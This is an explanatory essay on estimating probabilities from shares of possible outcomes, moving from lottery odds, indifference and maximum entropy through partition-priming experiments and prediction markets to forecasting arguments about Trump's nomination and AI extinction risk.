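# How likely is an outcome that occupies a small part of the possible futures?

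## How can the same ignorance give both even odds and one in millions?

Forecasters often argue that an outcome is improbable because it occupies only a few of the possible futures, just as a single lottery ticket is unlikely to win. Mathematicians and philosophers have disputed this way of turning a count of possibilities into a probability since at least the nineteenth century, because the count depends on how somebody divides the possibilities up. The dispute began with games of chance and later extended to physics and, more recently, to arguments about advanced AI and the long-term future.

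A lottery is the simplest case. In his December 2008 blog post *Disjunctions, Antipredictions, Etc*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI and human reasoning, retells a news story about a national lottery that was just starting in Australia. A man on the street told a reporter that he would play. When the reporter asked what he thought his odds were, he said, "Fifty-fifty, either I win or I don't."

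The man was stating a credence, which is a degree of belief in a statement on a scale from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). His credence in winning was 0.5. Odds express a credence p as the ratio of p to 1 − p, so a credence of 0.5 is 1 to 1, or even odds.

### One draw, divided three ways

Yudkowsky does not give the format of the Australian game, but in a common type of lottery, a machine draws 6 balls from 49 and a ticket wins the jackpot by matching all six in any order. The balls can come out in 49 × 48 × 47 × 46 × 45 × 44 = 10,068,347,520 different sequences. Each set of six can come out in 720 orders, so there are 10,068,347,520 / 720 = 13,983,816 combinations. A ticket names one combination, so if all are equally likely, the credence in winning should be 1/13,983,816, or about 0.00000007.

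The odds of winning the main jackpot of Canada's Lotto 6/49 are one in 13,983,816, according to the Ontario Lottery and Gaming Corporation, as reported in INsauga's *Odds of winning the lottery in Canada get better when this happens* (2025), a local news report. The jackpot is $5 million and a play costs $3. To a buyer who cares only about average winnings, a credence of 0.5 would make a chance at that jackpot worth $2.5 million. At the corporation's odds, it is worth about 36 cents, before counting the smaller prizes and the second draw that the $3 also pays for.

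The man and the lottery corporation can both appeal to what the economist John Maynard Keynes named the principle of indifference in 1921, which gives equal credence to cases when one has no reason to choose between them. They apply it to different partitions. A partition divides all the possibilities into cases that exclude each other. The man's has two cases, "win" and "lose", while the corporation's has 13,983,816, one for each possible draw. Yudkowsky thinks "win" and "not win" sounded to the man like equally simple descriptions, although "win" covers a single combination and "not win" covers all the rest.

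If the man gives his ticket a 0.5 probability of winning, he has 0.5 left for the 13,983,815 losing combinations. This follows from standard probability theory, in which probabilities are never negative, they total 1, and the probability of a group of exclusive cases is the sum of the probabilities of its members. If he spreads the remaining 0.5 evenly, each losing combination gets about 0.000000036, and he is treating the combination on his own ticket as almost fourteen million times as likely as any other.

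Other partitions are possible besides these two. One divides the draws by how many of the ticket's numbers they match, from none to six. That makes seven cases, and indifference among them gives a credence of 1/7, about 0.14, in winning the jackpot. But the seven cases contain very different numbers of combinations: 6,096,454 match none of the ticket's numbers, 5,775,588 match exactly one, 258 match five, and one matches all six.

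Weighting the seven cases by the number of combinations behind each requires a measure, a rule that assigns a weight to each part of a space of possibilities. The measure that weights every combination equally gives "no match" about 0.436 and "six matches" about 0.00000007. A measure is also necessary when the possibilities form a continuum, because they cannot be counted one by one. For a pointer spinning on a dial, the measure can be length along the rim, which gives a quarter of the rim a weight of 1/4.

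The target is the set of possible futures that contain the outcome in question. The target share is the fraction of the possibilities that lie in the target, and it has a definite value only under a stated partition or measure. The jackpot's target share is one half if the possibilities are divided into two cases, one seventh if they are divided into seven, and one in 13,983,816 if they are divided into the combinations.

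The Canadian game can give even odds in its second draw. The corporation first picks a winning ticket number and then draws a ball to decide which prize that ticket receives. There are 29 white balls and one gold ball at the start, and the gold ball pays the large jackpot. Each white ball drawn leaves fewer for the next time. Once only one white ball and the gold ball remain, the holder of the winning number has one chance in two of the jackpot, because each of the two cases is a single ball.

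### What the principle of indifference requires

Alan Hájek, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002), traces the idea that a probability is just a target share through Abraham de Moivre to Pierre-Simon Laplace. In 1718, de Moivre divided the number of chances for an event by the number of all chances. Laplace's version of 1814, which became the best known, added the condition that the cases be "equally possible", meaning that we are equally undecided about them. Hájek reports the standard objection that possibility does not come in degrees, so "equally possible" seems to mean "equally probable", and the definition then assumes what it was supposed to explain.

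Keynes avoids the circularity by wording the principle in terms of reasons. Alternatives get the same probability if there is no known reason to favour one over another. The principle then applies both when a person has no evidence and when the evidence is evenly balanced. Hájek doubts that the first situation arises outside artificial examples, since people know a good deal even about a coin, from experience and from physics. A lottery seems to be an example of the second, because the evidence about the machine and the balls bears equally on every combination, though the man on the street may have felt he had no evidence at all.

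Keynes himself warned that the rule as he had stated it could lead to contradictions. Terrence Fine, an electrical engineer who worked on the foundations of probability and whom Hájek quotes, gave the reason in 1973: a person truly ignorant about some alternatives is also ignorant about combinations and subdivisions of them, and the principle yields different numbers for each. (Geometry supplies sharper paradoxes of the same kind.)

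*The Principles of Probability* (Swanson, 2024) shows formally where the two lottery answers diverge. It starts from the names in a description of what a person knows. If exchanging some of those names leaves everything the person knows unchanged, then statements that trade places in the exchange must have equal probability. For example, a person may know only that a coin has two distinct sides and will land on one of them. Swapping the names of the sides leaves that knowledge unchanged, so the two sides have equal probability. Their probabilities add to 1, so each is 1/2.

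A book of unknown colour is either red or not red, so a naive application of indifference gives red a probability of 1/2. The same reasoning gives 1/2 for black and 1/2 for blue, and these cannot all hold because the total would exceed 1. In Swanson's system, the argument for 1/2 requires a second property to exchange with "red". The description contains none, since "not red" is only the denial of "red", so the rule allows any probability strictly between 0 and 1.

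Swanson's next case is closer to the lottery. A single trial has exactly one of two named properties, "success" and "failure". We can swap these names, so the probability of success is again 1/2. It therefore matters whether losing is described as a separate case or only as the absence of winning, a difference few people would notice in ordinary speech.

The same test applies to the combinations. A person who knows only that one of 13,983,816 combinations will come up can swap any two of them without changing what they know, so they must give each the same credence. If they also know that one combination wins and all the others lose, they can no longer swap "win" and "lose", because the description would then be false. Even odds and one in millions therefore come from slightly different states of ignorance, although a person in either state might say that they have no idea which numbers will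 come up.

### Maximum entropy

Indifference covers the case in which nothing separates the alternatives. Often a person knows something, though too little to fix every probability. Jaynes (1957), in *Information Theory and Statistical Mechanics*, proposed a more general rule for such cases: adopt the most spread-out distribution compatible with what is known. A distribution here is an assignment of probabilities to all the cases on a list, and entropy measures how spread out it is:

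H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

The sum runs over the cases, and pᵢ is the probability of case i. With base-2 logarithms, H is measured in bits. If one case has probability 1, H is zero. Jaynes described the distribution with the highest entropy as "maximally noncommittal with regard to missing information".

When a person knows only the list of n cases, the distribution with the highest entropy is the uniform one, which gives each case probability 1/n. If two cases have unequal probabilities a and b, with a larger than b, then moving a tiny amount of probability from the first to the second raises the entropy at a rate of log(a/b) per unit moved. Any uneven distribution can therefore be changed into one with higher entropy, so only the uniform distribution reaches the maximum, where the entropy H equals log n.

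Information reduces the number of possible outcomes. Suppose a viewer learns only that the winning combination includes the number 7. That leaves 1,712,304 combinations, and maximum entropy assigns each the same probability. A ticket with a 7 now has one chance in 1,712,304 of winning, and a ticket without one has none.

But the list of cases is an input to the calculation. The table compares the man's distribution, which puts 0.5 on his own combination and spreads the rest evenly over the others, with one that gives every combination the same probability.

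| Distribution | Entropy over "win" and "lose" | Entropy over all combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Half on the man's ticket, half spread over the rest | 1 bit (the maximum) | 12.87 bits |
| Equal probability for every combination | 0.0000018 bits | 23.74 bits (the maximum) |

Each distribution is the least committed one possible on one list but very committed on the other. Both people can therefore claim to have assumed as little as possible, and the formula gives no way to choose between their lists. An infinite list has no uniform distribution at all, because equal positive probabilities would add up to infinity and zeros would add up to zero. Someone then has to add a constraint, and Hájek notes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that there is no general theory for choosing it.

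Yudkowsky sides with the longer list. "You won't win the lottery" is his example of an antiprediction, a forecast that sounds confident but only denies that the outcome will fall in a small part of a widely spread distribution. To an imagined listener who objects that nobody can prove this, he replies that the listener is giving a tiny region of the possibilities too much weight by focusing on it. Contributors to LessWrong, a forum that grew out of his essays, define the term the same way and treat winning as one possibility among millions. Yudkowsky extended the idea to alien bodies and minds and to the speed of machine self-improvement, where nobody has a list of combinations to consult.

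### Share of the possibilities and frequency in the past

People who call an outcome unlikely because of "the base rate of the target" may mean either the target share or how often the outcome has occurred in a class of comparable past cases. From here on, "base rate" means only the second, and "reference class" means the class of past cases.

A bent coin shows how an outcome's target share can differ from its base rate. The coin has two sides, so heads has a target share of one half under the obvious partition. Suppose it has landed heads in 60 percent of a long series of tosses. The base rate of heads is then 0.6, but the possible outcomes are still just heads and tails. To get 0.6 by counting possibilities alone, we would need, say, ten equally possible cases with six favourable to heads, and Hájek asks what those cases could be.

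The lottery in Yudkowsky's story shows the opposite gap. It was just starting up, so it had no past draws to supply a base rate, but anyone who knew the rules could have computed the target share. To find a base rate, the man would have had to look at other lotteries and decide whether to count draws or tickets. In one Lotto 6/49 draw that INsauga describes, players held about 6.16 million selections. If they had all picked their numbers independently and at random, the chance that at least one selection matched all six would have been about 36 percent. Jackpots would therefore be fairly common per draw but extremely rare per ticket, and the rate per ticket is the one that applies to his.

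### The answers on offer

For an outcome that occupies a small part of the possible futures, one answer is one half, on the grounds that someone who knows nothing has no reason to lean either way. Another is the target share, which Yudkowsky uses for the lottery. A forecaster can instead use the historical base rate from a suitable reference class. Yudkowsky himself wrote that if he had seen the outcomes of a hundred planets in roughly our situation, he would be talking about those. A forecaster can also derive the probability from the process that produces the outcome, as an engineer might by examining how a lottery machine mixes the balls. Finally, some critics of the principle of indifference give a range instead of a single number, and in complete ignorance that range may run from 0 to 1.

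## Is one half the right answer when nothing is known?

The man in the Australian lottery story knew more than his answer of one half suggested, because he knew he would hold one ticket among many. In *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* (2023), Scott Alexander, an American psychiatrist and blogger, considers a question whose key words are meaningless, "are bloxors greeblic?" He argues that someone who is totally uncertain about a statement should assign it a probability of 50 percent.

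Alexander was responding to the economist Tyler Cowen, who had written that nobody can foresee the long-term effects of AI. Cowen called existential risk from AI "a distant possibility, just like every other future you might be trying to imagine". To Alexander, the word "distant" suggests a low probability, and uncertainty alone doesn't justify one. He argues that anyone who arrives at a figure other than 50 percent must be relying on something besides uncertainty and should explain what it is.

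### Why a statement and its denial should get the same credence

Let p be a person's credence that bloxors are greeblic. Their credence that bloxors are not greeblic is then 1 − p. If they have no reason to favour either statement, the two credences should be equal, so p = 1 − p and p = 1/2.

Swanson's rule about exchanging names does not require one half here, because "not greeblic" is only the denial of "greeblic". But someone who does not know the words cannot tell which description is the denial, since many English adjectives, such as "bald" and "extinct", name the absence of something. Suppose that "flurbish" means "not greeblic", and that somebody gives 10 percent to any claim containing an unfamiliar adjective. They will give 10 percent to both "bloxors are greeblic" and "bloxors are flurbish", although exactly one of these is true. The two credences must add up to 1, so anyone who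 gives the same credence to every such claim must give one half.

Leaning to one side without information can also worsen a forecaster's score. Forecasters often grade credences with the Brier score, the squared difference between the credence and the result, counting a true statement as 1 and a false one as 0. Lower scores are better. A credence of 0.5 scores 0.25 whatever happens. A credence of 0.1 scores 0.01 if the statement is false and 0.81 if it is true, which averages 0.41 when true and false statements are equally common. If nine in ten of the statements were false, 0.1 would average 0.09, much better than 0.5, but a person who knew that proportion would no longer be totally uncertain.

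Alexander's example of the opposite mistake comes from the start of the coronavirus pandemic. He says doctors looked for research on whether the virus could spread between people, found that nobody had done any, and announced that there was no evidence it could. They also had no evidence that it couldn't, so they were treating an untested statement as false by default, like the person who gives 10 percent to every unfamiliar adjective.

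Alexander doesn't recommend one half for every untested statement, though. If there is no evidence that a drug cures cancer, he suspects that it doesn't, because most things don't cure cancer. We know something about drugs and cancer but nothing about bloxors. After a lot of thought, he put the chance that AI will cause human extinction at 33 percent. So he moves away from one half when he discusses a real event, and he uses the bloxor argument mostly as a check on people who claim to get some other number out of pure ignorance.

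### Rivals, conjunctions and the word "not"

Three statements that exclude each other, such as that the book of unknown colour is red, that it is black and that it is blue, cannot all have a credence of one half. Anyone who bets as if they could will lose money. Suppose exactly one of three candidates will get a job, and you give each a credence of one half. If you trade at prices equal to your credences, you will pay 50 cents per candidate for a ticket that pays $1 if that candidate is hired. You spend $1.50 on the three tickets and only one pays out, so you lose 50 cents whoever is hired. With seven candidates, you would spend $3.50 to get $1 back.

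If exactly one of n statements is true, their credences must average 1/n. At most two can have a credence of one half, and if two do, all the others must have zero.

Statements with several parts raise a different problem. Someone who knows nothing about bloxors or snerts might give a credence of one half to A ("bloxors are greeblic"), to B ("snerts are plovish"), and to "A and B". Their credence in "A and not B" is their credence in A minus their credence in "A and B", which is zero. They are now certain that if bloxors are greeblic, snerts are plovish, even though they know nothing about either.

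The symmetry argument gives a better answer here. If there is no reason to favour A over its denial, whether or not B is true, and no reason to favour B over its denial, whether or not A is true, then four combinations are equally likely: both true, only A true, only B true, and neither true. Each gets 1/4. By the same reasoning, a conjunction of ten unrelated nonsense statements gets 1/1,024, and the claim that at least one of the ten is true gets 1,023/1,024. The words "and" and "or" therefore carry information even when every noun and adjective is gibberish. Someone who saw a single unfamiliar word meaning "A and B" would reasonably start at one half, and should drop to a quarter on learning the definition.

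Finally, any event at all can be put in the form "it happens or it doesn't", as the man on the street did with his ticket, so the form can't tell us anything about which events are likelier. If the event is next Sunday being the hottest day of the week, "it doesn't" covers six days, each of the same kind as Sunday. Somebody who knows that already has a reason to treat the two sides differently. (With continuous quantities it may be unclear what counts as "the same kind", which is the trouble in Bertrand's paradox about random chords of a circle.)

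One half is therefore a good answer for a single statement only when the person knows of no alternatives to it, knows of no parts it can be divided into, and has no idea how often similar statements are true. Few statements about the future meet these conditions.

### What people mean by "fifty-fifty"

Many people who say "50 percent" seem to mean that they don't know the probability. Several surveys in the 1990s asked people to estimate the chances of fairly unlikely events, such as dying from breast cancer, and found a suspicious cluster of answers at 50. Fischhoff and Bruine de Bruin (1999), in *Fifty-fifty=50%?*, traced the cluster to the format of the question. It appeared when people had to come up with a number themselves, and vanished when they were given a scale with explicit options. The researchers concluded that the open question leads some people to write 50 because they think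 of "fifty-fifty" as meaning "I have no idea".

A few such answers can distort an average. If 90 people put a risk at 5 percent and another 10 write 50 because they don't know, the average is 9.5 percent, nearly double what the people with an opinion believe. Bruine de Bruin, Fischbeck and colleagues (2002), in *What Number is "Fifty‐Fifty"?*, treated these answers as a problem for anyone who relies on such judgements and studied how to redistribute the excess 50s over the rest of the scale. Bruine de Bruin and Carman (2018), in *Measuring subjective probabilities*, found fewer "fifty-fifty" answers with visual scales than with open questions.

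People also tend to answer "50" to questions about money. *What can we learn from the fifties?* examines what Americans expected from shares in three waves of the Survey of Economic Expectations between 1999 and 2001. At least 65 percent of the "50" answers conveyed no information.

Someone who accepts Alexander's rule can mean something different by 50% than the people in these surveys do. The rule implies that someone who knows nothing about bloxors should consider a bet at even odds fair. A survey respondent who writes 50 for the risk of dying from a particular cancer would probably not bet on it at even odds, and it would be foolish to do so.

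### How the wording of a question changes the answer

If people start from equal shares when they know little, their answers should depend on how many cases they have in mind. Craig Fox and Yuval Rottenstreich tested this in *Partition Priming in Judgment Under Uncertainty* (2003) by asking about the same event in two ways. They asked some participants for the probability that "Sunday will be hotter than any other day next week", which suggests two cases, Sunday is hottest or it isn't, and an equal share of 1/2. They asked others for the probability that "the hottest day of the week will be Sunday", which suggests seven cases and an equal share of 1/7.

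The participants were students, and the groups were small. Ding and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty*, collected the original figures before repeating most of the experiments. The first experiment asked about Sunday's temperature, a women's lacrosse league and the share price of General Motors. Among the 41 people who saw the two-case wording, 19 percent of answers were one half, compared with 8 percent among the 53 who saw the many-case wording. Answers equal to 1/n, where n is the number of days, teams or companies, made up 19 percent of answers to the two-case wording and 49 percent of answers to the many-case wording.

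Fox and Rottenstreich tested whether the many-case wording just makes any event sound less likely. They asked 42 people how likely it was that the warmest day of the coming week would fall on a weekday. Giving each day an equal share makes the probability 5/7, or about 0.71, so the many-case wording should raise answers here. The average answer was 0.72 with that wording and 0.61 with the two-case wording.

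The wording also affected people's estimates when they had relevant information. In another experiment, participants read that a company would offer jobs to 10 of its 100 applicants, and then read part of a recommendation letter that described one applicant, K.T., as bright and hardworking but somewhat set in her ways. The median estimate of K.T.'s chances was 40 percent with the two-case wording and 23 percent with the many-case wording.

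In the last experiment, participants made a choice instead of giving estimates. They could take $10 for certain, or $50 if General Motors rose by more than each of the other 29 companies in the Dow Jones Industrial Average that day. A person who cares only about average winnings should take the gamble if they think the chance of winning is above 10/50, or 20 percent. The gamble is worth $1.67 on average if all 30 companies are equally likely to rise the most, and $25 if General Motors has a one-half chance. Of the participants given the two-case wording, 23 percent took the gamble, compared with 11 percent of those given the many-case wording.

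Ding and Feldman ran the new version online with 603 Americans, 300 of whom saw the two-case wording throughout. They replaced General Motors with IBM because General Motors had left the index, and told participants that the lacrosse league had seven teams. Their median answers were as follows.

| Event | Equal share suggested by the two wordings | Median answer, two-case wording | Median answer, many-case wording |
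|---|---|---|---|
| Sunday is the hottest day | 50% and 14% | 23.75% | 15% |
| Michigan wins the lacrosse scoring title | 50% and 14% | 20% | 15% |
| IBM rises the most in the index | 50% and 3% | 10% | 5% |
| The warmest day is a weekday | 50% and 71% | 60% | 71% |
| K.T. gets a job offer | 50% and 10% | 70% | 50% |

All five medians moved in the predicted direction, but the effects were generally smaller than in 2003, and the IBM difference was too weak to distinguish from chance. The gamble result did not replicate. In the new study, 21 percent took the gamble with the two-case wording and about 24 percent with the other, although these participants chose hypothetically, whereas some participants in 2003 could win the money.

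The wording seems to influence people's answers without determining them. Very few people in the table answered like the man in the lottery story. Even when the Sunday question was worded as two cases, only 19 percent of answers were within five points of one half, and 34 percent were within five points of one seventh.

Fox and Clemen (2005) suggest in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis* that the bias towards equal probabilities arises because people start by giving every case on the list the same probability, then adjust towards what they believe but stop too soon. They found the bias in five studies, for both separate events and continuous quantities. It was weaker in people who knew more about the subject, but top experts in decision analysis, whose work includes drawing up such lists for other people, were susceptible too.

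A simple formula captures the idea. *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* models a judged probability as a weighted mixture of the support a person sees for an event and an equal share. With n cases, it can be written as

judged probability = (1 − w) × support + w × 1/n

where w is the weight on the equal share. If w is 0, the list has no influence, and if w is 1, the person simply divides by the number of cases. We can get a rough w from Ding and Feldman's data by dividing the difference between the average answers by the difference between the equal shares. For the Sunday question the averages were 31.93 and 26.66 percent, so w is about 5.3/35.7, or 0.15. It is about 0.31 for K.T.'s job offer, 0.47 for the weekday question and only 0.04 for IBM. These figures assume that everybody adopted the partition that the wording suggested, which they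 surely didn't, so they can't be read as fixed properties of people's minds.

People's probability judgments can depend on the partition even when they give a range instead of a single number. *Partition priming in judgments of imprecise probabilities* reports two studies in which untrained people gave lower and upper probabilities, and their ranges depended on the partition.

### Prices in prediction markets

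One might expect markets to remove the bias, because a trader who notices it can profit. If contracts that pay $1 on each half of an event together cost more than a contract that pays $1 on the whole event, a trader can sell the halves, buy the whole, and make money whatever happens.

Sonnemann, Camerer and colleagues (2013), in *How psychological framing affects economic market prices in the lab and field*, looked for the bias in four sets of market data. A Journalist's Resource summary with the same title gives many of the details. The first set came from a laboratory experiment in which 192 people traded contracts on financial, sports and weather events. The researchers divided the possible values of each quantity into four intervals. They merged the two lowest intervals for one group of traders and the two highest for another, so each group traded three contracts and no group could trade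 both a merged interval and its two parts.

One of the quantities was the temperature in Münster, Germany. In the group that saw the upper intervals separately, the contract for 20 to 23.9 degrees Celsius traded at 0.354 and the contract for 24 degrees or more traded at 0.496, for a total of 0.85. In the group that saw them merged, the contract for 20 degrees or more traded at about 0.707, or about 0.14 less. The average gap was 0.267 for financial events, 0.229 for sports and 0.149 for weather.

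With three contracts, the equal share of a merged interval is 1/3 and the equal share of its two separate halves is 2/3, so the formula predicts a gap of w/3. The observed gaps are large, and they give a w of about 0.80 for finance, 0.69 for sports and 0.45 for weather. The calculation assumes that each group's three prices add up to 1, so some of the gap may instead come from traders overpaying for contracts in general.

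The effect also appeared outside the laboratory. In a game that lasted several weeks, 456 players bet on how many games four basketball teams would win in the NBA playoffs and how many goals four football teams would score at the World Cup. The probabilities they gave to separate intervals added up to more than those they gave to the comparable merged intervals, by a median of 0.20 for basketball and 0.15 for football. In 153 markets on economic statistics, prices predicted the statistics adequately but leaned towards equal probabilities for all the intervals. Well-informed traders at major financial institutions took part in markets that the researchers studied, according to Caltech's *Psychology influences markets*.

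The fourth set covered 6.3 million racehorse starts from 1992 to 2001. Bettors overestimated long shots more in races with fewer horses. The equal-share account predicts this, because an equal share is 20 percent in a field of five and about 8 percent in a field of twelve. Racing specialists have other explanations for why bettors like long shots. The researchers accept that a rival theory might explain any one of their four results, but they argue that none explains all four.

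### Lists of endings

In the experiments, researchers chose the partitions in advance. In an argument about the future, the person making the case usually writes the list of possibilities, and can make it as long as they like.

Alexander illustrates this with an alien starship, a hundred miles long, approaching Earth. The aliens might want to share their technology, study us, convert us to their religion, or buy uranium and leave. They might be long dead. They might thrive at 800 degrees Fahrenheit and be on their way to colonise Venus. One could list a hundred outcomes, of which "the aliens kill all humans" is only one, and conclude that the danger is 1 percent. Adding another hundred harmless outcomes would lower the estimate to 0.5 percent, even though nothing about the ship had changed.

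This is one of Alexander's guesses at what Cowen meant by calling all the possibilities distant. (Another is that Cowen was appealing to a low base rate, which Alexander rejects because nobody has a record of such encounters.) He objects that there is no reason for the endings to be equally specific or equally likely. He imagines that the aliens' religion requires them to give gingerbread cookies to one civilisation every 555 galactic years. If that counts as one scenario, so does the same story with 556 years, and we can have as many scenarios as there are numbers.

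The same method can also give the opposite result. A pessimist could list 99 ways for the aliens to kill everyone, such as plague, heat or a refuelling accident, add "they leave us alone", and get a 99 percent chance that everyone dies. The number of entries depends on how many the author chooses to write down. It would be informative only if there were an independent reason to give the entries equal weight, as there is with the combinations in a lottery.

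Few people would give every outcome an exactly equal share, but even a partial drift towards equal shares can distort an estimate. Suppose that a person's evidence supports a 10 percent chance of a good outcome, and that w, the weight on equal shares, is 0.3, which is within the range from the experiments. The person's estimate then depends on how the outcomes are divided, even though the evidence stays the same. If the choice is between "good" and "bad", the formula gives 0.7 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 0.5, or 22 percent. If the good outcome is split into 15 separate stories and the bad one is left whole, the 15 judgements add up to 0.07 + 0.3 × 15/16, or about 35 percent. If the bad outcome is split into 15 instead, the estimate for the good one falls to about 9 percent.

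Yudkowsky attached a warning about this to a market he set up on Manifold, a prediction site that uses play money. In the market, *If Artificial General Intelligence has an okay outcome*, people bet on what the reason will be if AI with human-level general ability turns out all right. "Okay" means that the future attains at least 20 percent of the value it could have had and that people now alive do not die or suffer some other awful fate. Yudkowsky wrote 15 possible reasons, labelled A to O, including worldwide coordination to delay powerful AI, a new kind of AI that is easier to align, and AI systems doing the alignment research themselves. He warned that his ability to invent 15 stories is no evidence that they have more total probability, particularly when he has not listed the many ways for things to go badly. The short descriptions also leave out most of the reasons why each story is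 unlikely, so readers can overestimate the probability of each one.

He also added a joke option, in which reality gives the categories more probability because it is impressed by how many there are, and traders gave that option a 3 percent chance.

The prices on this market are probabilities given that the outcome is okay, so they would add up to 100 percent whether an okay outcome was nearly certain or nearly impossible. At one point the leading option stood at 17 percent, the next at 15 and the third at 13, and all the visible options together came to nearly 100 percent. If the chance of an okay outcome were 10 percent, the leading option would have an overall chance of 1.7 percent.

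TFD's forum post *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* explains the arithmetic behind the warning. The probability that one of several mutually exclusive events will happen is the sum of their probabilities, so small overestimates add up. Overestimating each of 15 stories by 2 percentage points raises the total by 30 points. TFD notes that people rarely do the sum explicitly. More often they just say that the case for something "is disjunctive", meaning that it could happen in many ways, and leave the overestimate implicit.

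### Six stages to a nomination

A forecaster can also make an event look unlikely by dividing the path to it into steps. In August 2015 the American statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump about a 2 percent chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. *Multiple stage fallacy*, an entry on the AI Alignment Forum, lists the six stages that Silver thought Trump would have to survive: "Free-for-all", "Heightened scrutiny", "Iowa and New Hampshire", "Winnowing", "Delegate accumulation" and "Endgame". Silver gave Trump at best a 50 percent chance at each stage, and six 50 percent chances multiplied together come to about 1.6 percent.

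Trump won the nomination. That alone doesn't prove the 2 percent estimate wrong, since events with that probability happen about one time in fifty. Yudkowsky pointed to a better test in a Facebook post in March 2016, when Trump had passed four of the six stages. If the last two were still 50 percent each, his chance of winning the nomination should have been 25 percent, but prediction markets put it at 74 percent.

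Yudkowsky named this reasoning the multiple-stage fallacy and described three errors behind it. First, people forget that the probability of each stage should assume success in all the earlier ones. Second, they overlook other routes to the outcome that skip some of the stages. Third, they tend to choose middling probabilities, so a long enough list of stages will drive the answer for anything towards zero. He thought the first error mattered most in Silver's case and the second hardly mattered.

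A made-up example shows how much the earlier stages can matter. Suppose we think there is a 20 percent chance that a candidate is strong, with a 90 percent chance of passing any given stage, and an 80 percent chance that he is weak, with a 40 percent chance of passing any given stage. Looked at in isolation, each stage has a probability of 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.4, which is exactly one half. But the chance of passing all six is

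0.2 × 0.9⁶ + 0.8 × 0.4⁶ ≈ 0.11

or seven times what we get by multiplying the halves. A candidate who has passed four stages is probably strong, with a probability of about 87 percent, and his chance of passing the last two is about 72 percent. A person could therefore be right to say "fifty-fifty" about every stage separately and still be badly wrong about the whole.

Silver later came to a similar figure. In a May 2016 retrospective, he wrote that 2 or 5 percent had been too low but that 10 or 15 percent "would have been entirely appropriate" (quoted in *We didn't just get unlucky*, a 2016 MetaFilter discussion post).

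Multiplying the probabilities of the steps is sound if the probabilities are the right ones, and some people think "fallacy" is the wrong word for the method. In his post, Yudkowsky singled out an estimate by the programmer Jeff Kaufman of the chance that cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them later) will work. Kaufman replied that his probabilities did assume success at the earlier steps, that he had left out other routes because he thought them much less likely, and that he would like to see more examples of the method failing before anyone called it a fallacy. A commenter on the post supported Yudkowsky on one point. If the freezing went surprisingly well, the most likely explanation might be that cryonics had become big and successful, and nearly all the later risks would then be lower. Making that adjustment properly for some thirty steps is hard. Another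 comment quoted a participant in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, who recalled that its top forecasters used the method all the time.

The dialogue *Generalization and the multiple stage fallacy* turns the same complaint against arguments for pessimism about AI. One character, Doomimir, supposes that two dozen things will change once AI becomes too powerful to correct, and that people will anticipate three-quarters of them. He doubts that all their solutions will work on the first try. The other character, Simplicia, asks whether this is much like the reasoning he has derided elsewhere. If each of the 18 solutions had an independent 90 percent chance of working, there would be only a 15 percent chance that all of them worked. But that figure depends on independence, as Silver's did, and a single good method might solve many of the problems together.

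Yudkowsky and Nate Soares included a detailed story of human extinction in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The book's online supplement, *One Extinction Scenario*, concedes that any particular path becomes very unlikely after only a few plausible choices. It adds that an outcome can be easier to predict than the path, because many paths may lead to the same outcome. That is correct as a point about probability, and it holds for good outcomes too. To estimate the chance of extinction from such stories, one would have to add up the probabilities of all the paths that end in extinction, including those nobody has thought of, and compare the total with that of all the paths that don't.

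## When does the target's share of the possibilities give its probability?

To find the chance of winning a lottery, a ticket holder only needs to know what share of the possible combinations the ticket covers, not all the ways the balls could collide to produce the winning numbers. Yudkowsky has argued since 2008 that we can answer some questions about alien life and advanced AI in a similar way, by asking how much of the space of possibilities an outcome takes up.

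### Aliens with five fingers

In *Disjunctions, Antipredictions, Etc*, Yudkowsky complains that television aliens tend to have two arms, two legs, five fingers on each hand and eyes where ours are. He considers "They won't look like humans" an antiprediction because it rules out only a small part of the possible body plans, though it may sound like a claim to know something about alien biology.

He treats minds the same way. If he predicts that aliens will have no sense of humour, people hear a specific claim, as though he had removed something from a normal mind. In his view, most possible minds never had a sense of humour. We have only met human minds, so we think of humour as normal and give too much weight to the small region of possible minds that have it.

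A made-up example shows how small such a region can be. If eight features describe a body, and each comes in three equally likely forms, the human combination has one chance in 3⁸, or 6,561. This result assumes that the features vary independently and that no form is more useful than another. If upright walkers nearly always have free hands, or if most large animals need eyes near the brain, the chance could be much higher.

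One commenter on the post raised this objection about humour, arguing that traits useful to many kinds of creature will be common and that humans probably have a good portion of them. Rhyme, for example, makes a poem easier to remember for any creature whose memory links words that sound alike, even though it looks like a human quirk. Another commenter replied that there are probably many other ways to solve the problems that humour solves, and that a solitary creature might have no use for it. Both were arguing about how minds come to exist, a question that counting possible minds doesn't answer.

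Yudkowsky's last example is the time an AI would take to improve itself from below human ability to far above it. He supposes that it starts on two-gigahertz processors and predicts that it will need either fewer than 10¹⁵ sequential operations or more than 10¹⁹, because the range between them isn't very wide. At two billion operations per second, that means less than about six days or more than about 160 years. The excluded range covers four of the roughly 61 powers of ten between the Planck time, a tiny unit used in physics, and the age of the universe. If each power of ten gets equal weight, the excluded range gets about 7 percent of the total.

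He calls this a "pretty naive version" of the argument, and it is easy to see why. Suppose we learned that each round of improvement required a new chip factory. We would then expect the process to take years, however small a part of the scale that is. (Equal weight for each power of ten is also a choice, and equal weight for each year would give a very different answer.)

### A narrow range of good futures

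Yudkowsky applied the idea to the future of humanity in a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said we can be ignorant over a wider space of outcomes than just good AI and evil AI, which people assume have equal odds. In his view, good outcomes are a fairly narrow range within that wider space. He therefore denies that his prediction of disaster requires special knowledge, and thinks that anyone who gives a good outcome a large probability needs a reason for doing so.

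Yudkowsky illustrated this with an extreme case. Someone who is very unsure about the future might consider every possible arrangement of the solar system's molecules equally probable. Hardly any of those arrangements contain humans, so that person should be nearly certain that humans will be gone. He immediately added that things aren't actually that bad. When people say they are unsure, he wants to know which space of possibilities they are spreading their uncertainty over.

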